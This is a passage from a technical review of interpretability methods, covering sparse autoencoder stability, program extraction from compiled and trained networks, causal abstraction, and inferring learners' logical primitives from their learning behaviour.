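Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both their test cases. Each of its features responds to activations near a reference point, and the features compete, so the number active can vary. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 for both clusters in the first experiment and did best on features from a small language model and an image model. But the researchers chose the test cases and the design together, and considered only concepts that never occur at the same time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proves that when several concepts are present at once, a dictionary of reference points covers their combinations and fails to separate the individual concepts.

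Another design assigns a block of several directions to each concept. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), this design recovered planted curves and surfaces better than an ordinary SAE, even one whose features were grouped after training. The grouped SAE became less accurate when the planted concepts tended to occur together, while the block design was unaffected. Again, the method whose prior matched the planted structure did better.

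Showing that a sparse autoencoder's assumptions match how a real network represents concepts requires separate evidence. Hindupur and colleagues cite findings that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, which is a reason to use an autoencoder design that allows for such shapes.

### The same network with different seeds

An SAE's features can depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights. They matched the features of one SAE to those of the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them, and SAEs with 32,000 features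 trained on a small Pythia model shared 42%.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose description scored 0.865. Since an SAE can miss a meaningful feature that an equally good one finds, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

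In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across them. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and a stricter definition of a match.

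Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their activating less often. Unstable features also tended to concern the surface form of words. Their descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

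Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied similar regions of activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern by planting 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but described the plane with different directions in each run. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies a related cause. Ordinary SAEs treat every feature as a single direction, and their objective favours describing a multidimensional concept with extra, redundant directions. In such cases, the network may determine the plane while the random seed determines which directions within it the SAE lists as concepts.

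Seed stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although features could still score highly on automatic interpretability. A feature that reappears across seeds is therefore better evidence of learned structure than one that is merely easy to describe.

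But all 96 SAEs had the same design, so they could also agree because of a shared bias. In the same study, at similar levels of sparsity, 81% of features were stable with a ReLU design and 52% with TopK, though ReLU explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%). ReLU's higher stability may mean that it finds more of the network's features, or that its assumptions lead it to the same approximation every time.

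### The case for SAEs as a tool for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend SAEs by separating two uses. One is detecting a concept the researcher already has in mind, or making a model express it. Simpler methods, such as training a classifier directly on the network's activations or writing a prompt, have often done better at this. The other is finding candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't yet know which ones matter. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially useful for this because they produce a list specific enough to be informative and short enough to search.

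Their main reply to doubts about reliability is that researchers can test a candidate concept without the SAE that produced it. Suppose a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers. They can label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether the labels predict readership. If they do, the finding holds whether the SAE found the concept because of its prior, its random seed or the structure of the text.

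That test supports a conclusion about headlines and readers, so it doesn't show that a network has the concept. A claim about a network needs a follow-up test that involves the network itself. Peng and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended with that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues then supported the idea with interventions.

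Follow-up tests can rule out false candidates, but they can't find concepts that the SAE missed. In the planted data where features occurred at uneven rates, most of the missed features were rare, which could be a serious gap for a researcher looking for unusual but dangerous behaviour.

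## Known programs and replacement tests: checking extracted programs against the network

Researchers who plant features in test data know which directions an extractor should find. To check an extracted program the same way, they need a network whose program is already known, or one built so that people can read it. When the program is unknown, they can replace the part of the network that the extracted program describes with the program itself and see whether the network still works.

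### Transformers compiled from code

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that change the value at each position of a sequence separately become multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process one position at a time. Operations that select positions and average their values become attention heads, which move information between positions.

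For example, one RASP program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the vector that the layers share, so the variables never overlap.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from compiled transformer weights, using a large set of paired examples. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote were functionally equivalent to the originals. If the second figure includes the first, then in roughly 40% of cases the model wrote a program that behaves like the original but is written differently. The test was very easy, because the model wrote in the language from which the networks were built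 and had been trained on many networks from the same compiler, yet it often recovered only the function and not the original program.

Lindner and colleagues themselves regard tests on compiled transformers as a "minimum bar". In one of their experiments, a little training was enough to make a known program an inaccurate description of the network. The program sorts numbers by counting how many others are smaller than each one and moving it to the position given by that count. The researchers compressed the compiled network by training a single matrix to map the shared vector into fewer dimensions. They trained the compressed network to match the original's output at every layer as well as its final answer.

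The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. An extractor that correctly reported this encoding would score lower if the researcher still graded it against the source program. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later benchmark of 86 programs that addresses this problem. It trains each compressed network to respond to interventions as the uncompressed one does.

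Language models can now write known networks too. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the game Breakout, without training it. They then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to each independently translate the network into Python. The two models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

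Both models also described the network's internals the way Astra had when writing the network. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. This is better evidence than matching moves, because the researchers could compare the description with a stated plan. But the network was unusually easy to read, with only 4% of its weights nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own, Astra worked out where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, and it often named a familiar game instead. Those answers probably came from Astra's prior knowledge of games.

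### Programs from trained recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracted programs from trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a *hidden state*. Its method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly. The hidden states of such a network often fall into tight clusters, which MIPS treats as combinations of bits or whole numbers. MIPS then tabulates how each input changes the state and searches for the shortest formula that fits the table.

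MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, did not solve from examples. On binary addition, it rediscovered the method taught in schools, with one bit for the current digit of the answer and another for the carry.

The four clusters in the addition network come from its activations, but their labels depend partly on MIPS, which tries all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest Python program. The four clusters can be split into two pairs in three ways: by the digit, by the carry, and by whether the digit and the carry are equal. Any two of these splits identify the cluster, so "digit and carry" is one of three possible descriptions.

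The arrangement of the clusters could provide independent evidence for the labels. In this network the clusters form a parallelogram, so two of the splits separate opposite sides and the third separates the diagonals. If the digit and the carry correspond to the sides, the network's geometry supports those labels. MIPS doesn't use the arrangement when it chooses labels, and Michaud and colleagues report that the clusters look more random in some other networks.

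MIPS also simplifies a network before extracting its program, by changing the coordinates of the hidden state without changing the network's behaviour. The paper shows the effect on a network that adds the last five numbers. Without the simplification, the program has five variables with updates such as "b − e + 8", whereas with it the variables hold the last five inputs. A library learner could find the concept "the number two steps back" only in the simplified program, although both programs came from the same trained network.

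Nobody built these networks from MIPS's formulas, so this is a harder test than decompiling Tracr's output. It is still favourable because the researchers chose many of the tasks expecting this type of network to learn them, and dropped any that it failed to learn perfectly. MIPS failed on tasks such as finding the most frequent number because the networks stored continuous quantities. MIPS assumes a limited set of distinct states, so its language could not express the networks' solutions.

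### A transformer designed for extraction

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, changed the network to suit the extractor. Their Discrete Transformer stores each intermediate result as a separate number. Its attention heads learn to copy one value from one position, and each of its small MLPs normally takes only two numbers as input. During training, the researchers gradually make the network's selection of inputs all-or-nothing.

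To extract a program, the researchers test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest value in a window. They then use PySR to search for a formula that fits each MLP, and work backwards from the output to assemble the pieces. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. The method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot. However, the researchers excluded tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators cannot express, such as detecting palindromes. The extractor's language therefore closely matched both the network and the tasks.

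Even with this match, the extractor can add operations of its own. On a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is on, the extracted program simplifies to

x + y − 2xy

where x and y are the two bits. This is a correct formula for xor, but the MLPs in these networks don't multiply their inputs. They add up weighted inputs and usually apply ReLU to the totals. Another correct formula is x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), which uses only operations of this kind. Because the inputs are always 0 or 1, the data contain only four different cases, and the two formulas agree on all of them. The multiplication therefore comes from PySR.

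Zhang and colleagues also restricted the network and watched the extracted program change.

| Task | Usual program | Restriction | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the last two numbers | Compute it with ReLU | Remove the MLPs | Copy the largest value in the window |
| Motion of a spring, with input xₜ | yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ | Hide the last two outputs | yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ |

The two programs in each row are equivalent, so an extractor that used only behaviour should give the same answer for both networks. This extractor's answer changed with the network, which is good evidence that it responds to the network's internal workings. The test would be stricter if both networks could have used either program, but here each restriction made the usual program impossible.

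### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers that they had trained in the usual way. They first translated the whole network into a version of RASP designed to mirror a transformer's calculations. This translation is exact if the network's layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, but the program is far too long to read. They then removed every part whose removal hardly affected the output, and replaced learned tables of numbers with named operations from a library where they could. They accepted a program if its predictions matched the network's on at least 90% of inputs.

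The method often found short programs for networks that also worked on sequences longer than those in training. These included counting tokens to find the majority and counting open brackets to check whether they match. It did not find short, faithful programs for networks that failed on longer sequences. An extractor that sometimes fails is more informative than one that always returns a tidy result, like the parsers in the syntax experiments.

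Huang and colleagues suggest that the other networks use more entangled mechanisms. The extractor's assumptions might also contribute, because layer normalisation was easier to replace in the networks that coped with longer sequences. The names in the final programs depend on the library. If a network uses an operation the library lacks, the researcher has to interpret the learned numbers by hand.

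### Python programs for attention heads

The largest test of this kind used real language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. A head's attention weights for a text form a table, with an entry for each pair of words. The researchers showed the program-writing model examples of a head's tables for simple children's stories, and it wrote a program to predict the table from the text alone.

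The researchers scored the match by *intersection over union* (IoU). For each pair of words, they took the smaller and the larger of the real and predicted weights, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first word and 20% to the previous word, and a program predicts 100% for the first word. The IoU is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A program can therefore score quite well while leaving out part of what a head does.

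After one round of revision, the researchers compared each head with all the programs written for the heads of the same model.

| Model | Heads | Best program written for another head | Mean IoU of own program | Mean IoU of best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 95.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 99.9% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

(These averages come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 0.69 and 0.74 for the best programs.)

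Only about six heads in GPT-2, and one in TinyLlama, were best described by the program written for them. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. This is plausible because many heads attend mainly to the first token, and one program can describe that pattern in all of them. Choosing the best of several hundred programs would also raise the score somewhat, even if the programs had little to do with particular heads. In either case, a program synthesized from one head's examples is weak evidence of what distinguishes that head.

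### Putting the programs back

To test whether the programs captured what the heads contribute, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' attention tables with the programs' predictions while the models ran, starting with the heads whose programs fitted best. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing 25% of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. They could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss on question-answering tests.

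The researchers ran two controls to compare these numbers with the effects of other replacements. In one, they gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical program in place of one that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. The models therefore depend on where these heads attend, or at least are badly disrupted when the heads attend to the wrong places.

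In the other control, the researchers deleted the heads' contributions. Deleting heads did more harm than replacing them with programs at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them. The researchers think many of these heads are *attention sinks*, which direct attention to a token where it has little effect. A program can replace such a head successfully because the head does almost nothing. On the question-answering tests, replacement and deletion had nearly indistinguishable effects until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were replaced or deleted.

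A wrong program can give later layers wrong information, so outperforming one doesn't show that the right program supplies useful information. Deletion is therefore the better baseline for measuring what the programs contribute. The programs' advantage over deletion in GPT-2 and Llama-3B is good evidence that they capture something those models use.

That evidence concerns where a head attends. The replaced heads kept their own learned weights that determine what information they pass on, so the programs don't explain that part. Replacement also can't distinguish between two programs that predict the same table. In "Lily found a ball", a program that selects the subject and one that selects the first noun both pick "Lily". If the two programs pick the same word in nearly all the test sentences, either can replace the head, but only the first implies that the head represents subjects.

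### Grammatical tools in the synthesizer's language

Hayes and colleagues gave the synthesizer access to spaCy and NLTK, two software libraries for analysing language. With spaCy, a program can look up a word's part of speech or grammatical role in a line or two of code. They also prompted the synthesizer to look for patterns based on position and for "syntactic patterns", giving heads of phrases and modifiers as examples.

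These tools work like extra primitives, so "attend to the subject" is a short program that would otherwise have to contain a parser. A program for a group of words that merely tend to occur together in children's stories might still need a long list. The synthesizer did not explicitly minimise length, but a language model is more likely to write a program that is short and familiar. The prompt also named the model and the head, so the synthesizer could have drawn on published descriptions of GPT-2's heads.

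The researchers found that grammatical programs accounted for a larger share of the middle layers of GPT-2. The tools were the same for every layer, so they alone can't explain this pattern, though they could explain why the programs describe it in terms of grammar. The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. The researchers had planned to check that programs from different categories produce clearly different attention tables, and this check failed for all three models.

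The paper reports no experiment without the grammatical tools. A useful test would be to repeat the synthesis with only positions and word lists, then compare how well the two sets of programs replace the same heads. If the grammatical programs did better on new kinds of text, that would be evidence for grammatical concepts in the network. If both sets did equally well, the grammar might come from the tools.

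### Checking the variables inside a program

Replacement tests show whether a program can replace part of a network. *Causal abstraction*, a stricter framework, is used to test whether an algorithm's intermediate variables correspond to anything inside the network.

The program "(A or B) and not (A and B)" computes xor. When only A is on, the output is on, but changing the variable "A and B" to the value it has when both inputs are on switches the output off. To test the network, a researcher runs it with both inputs on, records the activity that is supposed to carry "A and B", and copies that activity into a run with only A on. If the network's output also switches off, it matches the program's. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs match.

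The researcher has to specify which activations represent each variable. An *alignment map* translates a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The translation must be reversible so that the researcher can make a swap and translate back. The simplest map uses individual neurons. A linear map can use any directions in the activation space, and a non-linear map can also stretch and bend the space. Researchers usually train the map so that the network's output after a swap matches the program's output after the same swap as often as possible.

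Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
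- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.

There is then always an alignment map that gives perfect agreement for swaps between real inputs. Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and then set new activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, so the network only has to preserve the input and produce the output.

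The second condition excludes some small networks, such as the one with hidden units for "A or B" and "A and B", from which no map could recover "A without B". Sutter and colleagues argue that larger networks usually satisfy the condition. They prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely does, if we ignore rounding.

### Perfect alignment with untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They began with a small network that tests whether two pairs of items are either both matching or both mismatched. They measured its agreement with an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, agreement dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, agreement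 was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% agreement even when the network had random weights.

They then used Pythia language models to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which cannot do the task, and achieved perfect agreement with randomly initialised models of every size. As with sparse autoencoders on random networks, a high score did not require the network to have learned anything.

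The maps did not always succeed. An algorithm that copies the first item before comparing it with the others stayed at around 50% agreement with the small network, whichever map the researchers used. They think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. In the name task, maps trained on one set of names did poorly on sentences with new names, which suggests they had partly memorised the training examples.

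### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations of a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute xor. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the task alone, that computed xor perfectly. They tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

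They also started from algorithms and searched for matching neurons. They tested "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A without B) or (B without A)". Both aligned perfectly with the same network, and there were 159 perfect alignments in total. A researcher can distinguish between these two programs by silencing a hidden unit if they have settled beforehand which unit carries "A and B", but not if they are free to choose the neurons, and the ranges of activity that count as "on", until a program fits.

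As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had only one. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible interpretations, so some of this variety is less serious than it sounds. But in the xor network, the algorithms themselves also differed.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Large language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they might also allow fewer explanations of each task, but nobody can count them exhaustively. The final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

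### Restricting the maps or accepting several explanations

One response is to allow only simple alignment maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map succeeded throughout. The linear result therefore seems to reflect the model more than the non-linear one does, but the researchers say they cannot justify this intuition formally. A linear map is appropriate if the network stores its variables linearly, which is one of the things the analysis is meant to determine.

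*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Using only linear maps may therefore miss little in language models, but this is not guaranteed.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also join unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations were less prone to this problem but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions isn't enough to establish where the network represents each variable; each variable must also have its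 own separate part of the network.

Restrictions work better when combined with the controls that researchers already use for probes. An alignment map should succeed on inputs that differ from its training examples, which the maps for the name task failed to do. It should also do much better on a trained network than on a random one. These checks can expose a map that performs the computation itself, but they may not rule out every competing algorithm, since both algorithms for xor could pass them.

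The other response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does this reliably may be good enough. A researcher who wants to know the agent's ontology needs more, but could still report what all the surviving explanations have in common. For the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, both algorithms compute xor, but neither "A and B" nor "A without B" is an intermediate step in both, so neither could go on the list of the network's concepts.

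## Model comparison: inferring an agent's primitives from how it learns

In most of these studies, the researcher chose the language of the extracted programs. Researchers can instead treat the language as a hypothesis about the agent and test several candidates against evidence. Psychologists have developed this approach with people, on the theory that people think by combining a few basic concepts in an inner *language of thought*. They study how people learn new concepts, because behaviour after learning is complete reveals very little about the language behind it.

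### What a half-learned rule reveals

Suppose we teach a learner a function of two inputs, A and B, by showing that the output is off when neither is on, and on when only A or only B is on. We then ask for the output when both are on. Only "or" and xor fit the examples. A learner who thinks in the or-language finds "or" 3,125 times as probable as xor, so it will almost certainly answer "on". A learner who thinks in the xor-language finds xor 125 times as probable as "or", so it will almost certainly answer "off". If learners choose answers in proportion to these probabilities, a single "on" favours the or-language by about 126 to 1.

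We can infer which language each learner uses from its guess before the last example, but not from its behaviour after we reveal the answer, because by then both learners know the function and respond identically. The prior here belongs to the learner, not the extractor, and the learner's guesses are evidence about it.

The same approach can provide indirect evidence about equivalent programs. The shortest program for xor in the or-language differs from the shortest in the without-language, and no record of a network computing xor can show which one it uses. But "A and B" takes three symbols in the or-language and four in the without-language, while "A without B" takes four in the or-language and three in the without-language. A learner who picks up "A and B" more easily than "A without B" is therefore more likely to use the or-language. This is evidence about the learner's program for xor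 only if the learner builds xor from the same primitives and uses the shortest program.

Each candidate set of primitives defines a prior that favours rules with shorter descriptions in those primitives, and the learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule after each labelled example. The probability that the learner says a new object belongs to the category is the total probability of the rules that include it. Repeating this calculation after each example gives a predicted learning curve, which dips wherever the simplest rules give the wrong answer. The researcher then compares primitive sets by how probable they make the learner's actual answers, including the mistakes, much as Immer and colleagues compared probes by their model evidence.

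### The logical primitives people seem to use

*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) applied this method to 1,596 people learning the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Participants saw 25 sets of one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and size. For each set, they judged which objects were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen as they moved on to the next set. The word had one of 108 meanings, ranging from "blue" to "the same shape as one of the largest blue objects".

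Each meaning had two sequences of sets. The researchers fitted each language's parameters to people's answers on one sequence and scored its predictions on the other, which penalises languages that fit well only because they have more parameters. The parameters included a probability for each primitive, as well as allowances for random answers and fading memory.

The mistakes we should expect a learner to make depend on the primitives in its language. When the researchers taught their model "exactly one other element is the same colour" in a language that had "there exists" but not "exactly one", the model settled on "another object is the same colour". Adding "exactly one" as a primitive would make the correct rule much shorter, and so easier to find.

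They began with the meanings that need only Boolean logic, such as "circle or blue". The table shows how far each language scored below the best one, in natural-log units of probability.

| Language | Points below the best |
|---|---|
| and, or, not, implies, if and only if | 0 |
| and, or, not, if and only if | 8 |
| and, or, not, in one of two fixed formats | 36 and 47 |
| and, or, not | 130 |
| and, or, not, implies | 144 |
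| Only "not both" (NAND) | 519 |
| Only "neither" (NOR) | 563 |
| The best set, without a preference for short rules | 2,825 |

NAND can express every Boolean rule, so nobody could rule it out as a primitive from what people eventually learn. But NAND makes "not both circle and blue" simpler (three symbols) than "circle and blue" (seven symbols), and people were more accurate on "circle and blue".

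The evidence that learners prefer short rules is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of primitives. The best set leads the next by 8.3 points, which would mean odds of about 4,000 to 1 if the model were exactly right. However, the order of the top four sets changed when Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the fitting, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the best set and the next four, including plain "and, or, not". The data count against NAND and NOR but don't establish whether "if and only if" is a primitive.

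The researchers then used all 108 meanings to test 16 combinations of *quantifiers*, which describe how many things satisfy a condition. First-order quantifiers range over objects, as in "there exists a blue object". Second-order quantifiers range over properties, as in "there is a colour that all the objects share". The best language added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one" to the full Boolean set and scored 2,821 points higher than the Boolean set alone. Adding second-order quantifiers lowered the score in all eight comparisons.

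This is good evidence that people learn some rules with first-order quantifiers, but weaker evidence about which ones. A language with only "there exists" and "for all" scored 306 points below the best language, and one with only "at most one" was 440 points below. The best language also explained only 66% of the variance in people's answers, compared with 88% for the Boolean meanings. The second-order quantifiers in the test were simplified to range only over particular colours, shapes and sizes. Piantadosi and colleagues emphasise that they measured which concepts come naturally in this task. People can understand NAND and second-order statements, even if they don't readily use them to guess what "wudsy" means.

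### Whether the method can find the right set

Nobody knows people's true primitives, so the experiment can't show whether the method identifies them correctly. In *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data* (2023), Carcassi and Szymanik tested the method on simulated learners whose language they had chosen, much as other researchers plant features to test sparse autoencoders.

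The researchers considered 358 languages, each built from a different subset of nine logical operators. All the languages could express all 65,536 possible categories of objects described by four yes-or-no properties. Simulated participants saw some members of a category and judged whether the remaining objects belonged to it. The researchers then calculated the probability of each language given these judgments.

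In *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought*, Szymanik reports 25,776 simulated experiments, one for every combination of the 358 languages, four numbers of examples (from 1 to 15), six numbers of participants (from 1 to 250) and three strengths of simplicity bias. Recovery was better with more participants, a stronger simplicity bias and fewer operators in the language.

The simplicity bias matters because learners who don't care how long a rule is behave the same way in every language that can express the same rules, so their answers contain no information about the primitives. The number of operators probably matters for a similar reason, since learners have less basis for preferring one rule to another when all the rules are short. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that a language with all nine operators can express each of the 65,536 categories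 in at most eight symbols, while one with only "or" and "not" needs up to 35.

In a second design, simulated participants judged all 16 possible objects one at a time and received feedback on each. When the participants had a strong simplicity bias, the researchers recovered most of the true languages and seldom identified the wrong one. Choosing each new object to be as informative as possible did not help.

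Summaries of this work differ sharply. The 2023 paper concludes that the vast majority of the languages are recoverable in principle, though it stresses that this depends on the experiment's design. *Cognitive Thermometers*, which shares an author with it, describes success in "well under one percent" of the simulated experiments. Both statements could be true if the 2023 paper counts the languages recovered under the best conditions and the later one counts experiments under all conditions, many of which involved few participants or a weak bias. The lower figure is a useful warning for anyone planning a real experiment, because a researcher can recruit more people but can't strengthen the participants' simplicity bias.

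These results also make the human findings less secure, because the best Boolean set for people had five operators and larger sets are harder to identify.

Even in the unsuccessful simulations, the true language was always among the candidates, and the learners had exactly the form of simplicity bias that the researchers assumed. With a real learner, either assumption could be false, and the comparison would still rank one of the candidates first.

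### Which concepts networks find hard

A neural network has no explicit primitives, but some concepts may be harder for it to learn than others. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2022), Carcassi and Szymanik trained 25 small networks on each of the 65,536 categories and measured each category's difficulty by the average error during training. They then compared this difficulty with the length of the category's shortest formula in each of the 358 languages.

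Categories with longer formulas tended to be harder for the networks whichever language the researchers used, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. Most of this variation depended on whether the language contained xor or its opposite, "if and only if". These operators give short formulas to categories that are especially hard for networks of this type, so formula length correlated much less with difficulty in languages that included them.

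Anyone arguing that a network probably computes a short program needs this kind of evidence. For these networks, it favours the or-language over the xor-language. However, it concerns which functions are hard to learn, and a network that has learned xor could compute it in either of two ways. The researchers also tested only one architecture. Languages with more operators tended to have higher correlations, possibly because they give more categories the same length. The language with the highest correlation therefore isn't necessarily the most accurate.

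Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring simplicity by ease of learning instead of formula length. In studies of quantifiers such as "at least four", the order of difficulty was similar for LSTMs and transformers, which have very different architectures. This measure doesn't require a choice of primitives, although it depends on how researchers present the concepts to the network. But it can only rank whole concepts, so it can't replace a method that divides them into parts.

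Language models can learn a new concept from examples in a prompt, so researchers can also study learning in a network that has finished training. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, gave four models 20 labelled examples of an invented word such as "bnik", which might mean "between 5 and 10". As the number of operators in the shortest definition rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for the largest model, Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B. The models seem to have a simplicity bias, which the method requires. The researchers measured complexity in only one logical language, so the experiment doesn't show which primitives fit the models best.

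### Better predictions without a list of primitives

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, 2025) gave the "wudsy" task to language models, describing the objects in words. They tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers to one sequence for each rule and tested it on the other. It explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, while Piantadosi and colleagues reported 66% for their best language. Tuning the same model on the correct answers made it more accurate at the task but explained only 57.6% of the variance, so the model tuned on people's answers did not predict them well simply because it had learned the rules.

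The tuned model predicted people about as well on 20 rules left out of the tuning. But these rules shared components with rules it was tuned on, and the tuning made almost no difference on two new rules about majorities and minorities.

Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. For the Boolean rules, its statements matched 96.3% of its own answers, but they were often longer than necessary. For example, it described "circle or blue" as the equivalent "blue or (yellow or green circle)". It failed to find any of the three rules based on xor. For rules that required quantifiers, its final statements listed combinations of features and never used a quantifier.

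Loo and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes do the same, adding features to a rule as new examples arrive instead of looking for the shortest rule. If so, the languages that Piantadosi and colleagues compared may not have included the true account of how people learn. The evidence for this is indirect, because the stated rules came from GPT-4 while the close match to people came from Gemma. GPT-4 might also have produced its answers without using the terms in its stated rules. Researchers could infer a language model's primitives more directly by fitting the competing languages to the model's own mistakes.

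In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) combined the two approaches. They simplified the best Bayesian model from the 2016 study and used it to generate 200,000 practice tasks. They trained a network on these tasks to imitate the Bayesian model, then tuned the network on people's answers. The table shows how well each model predicted answers that were not used to fit it. Scores closer to zero are better.

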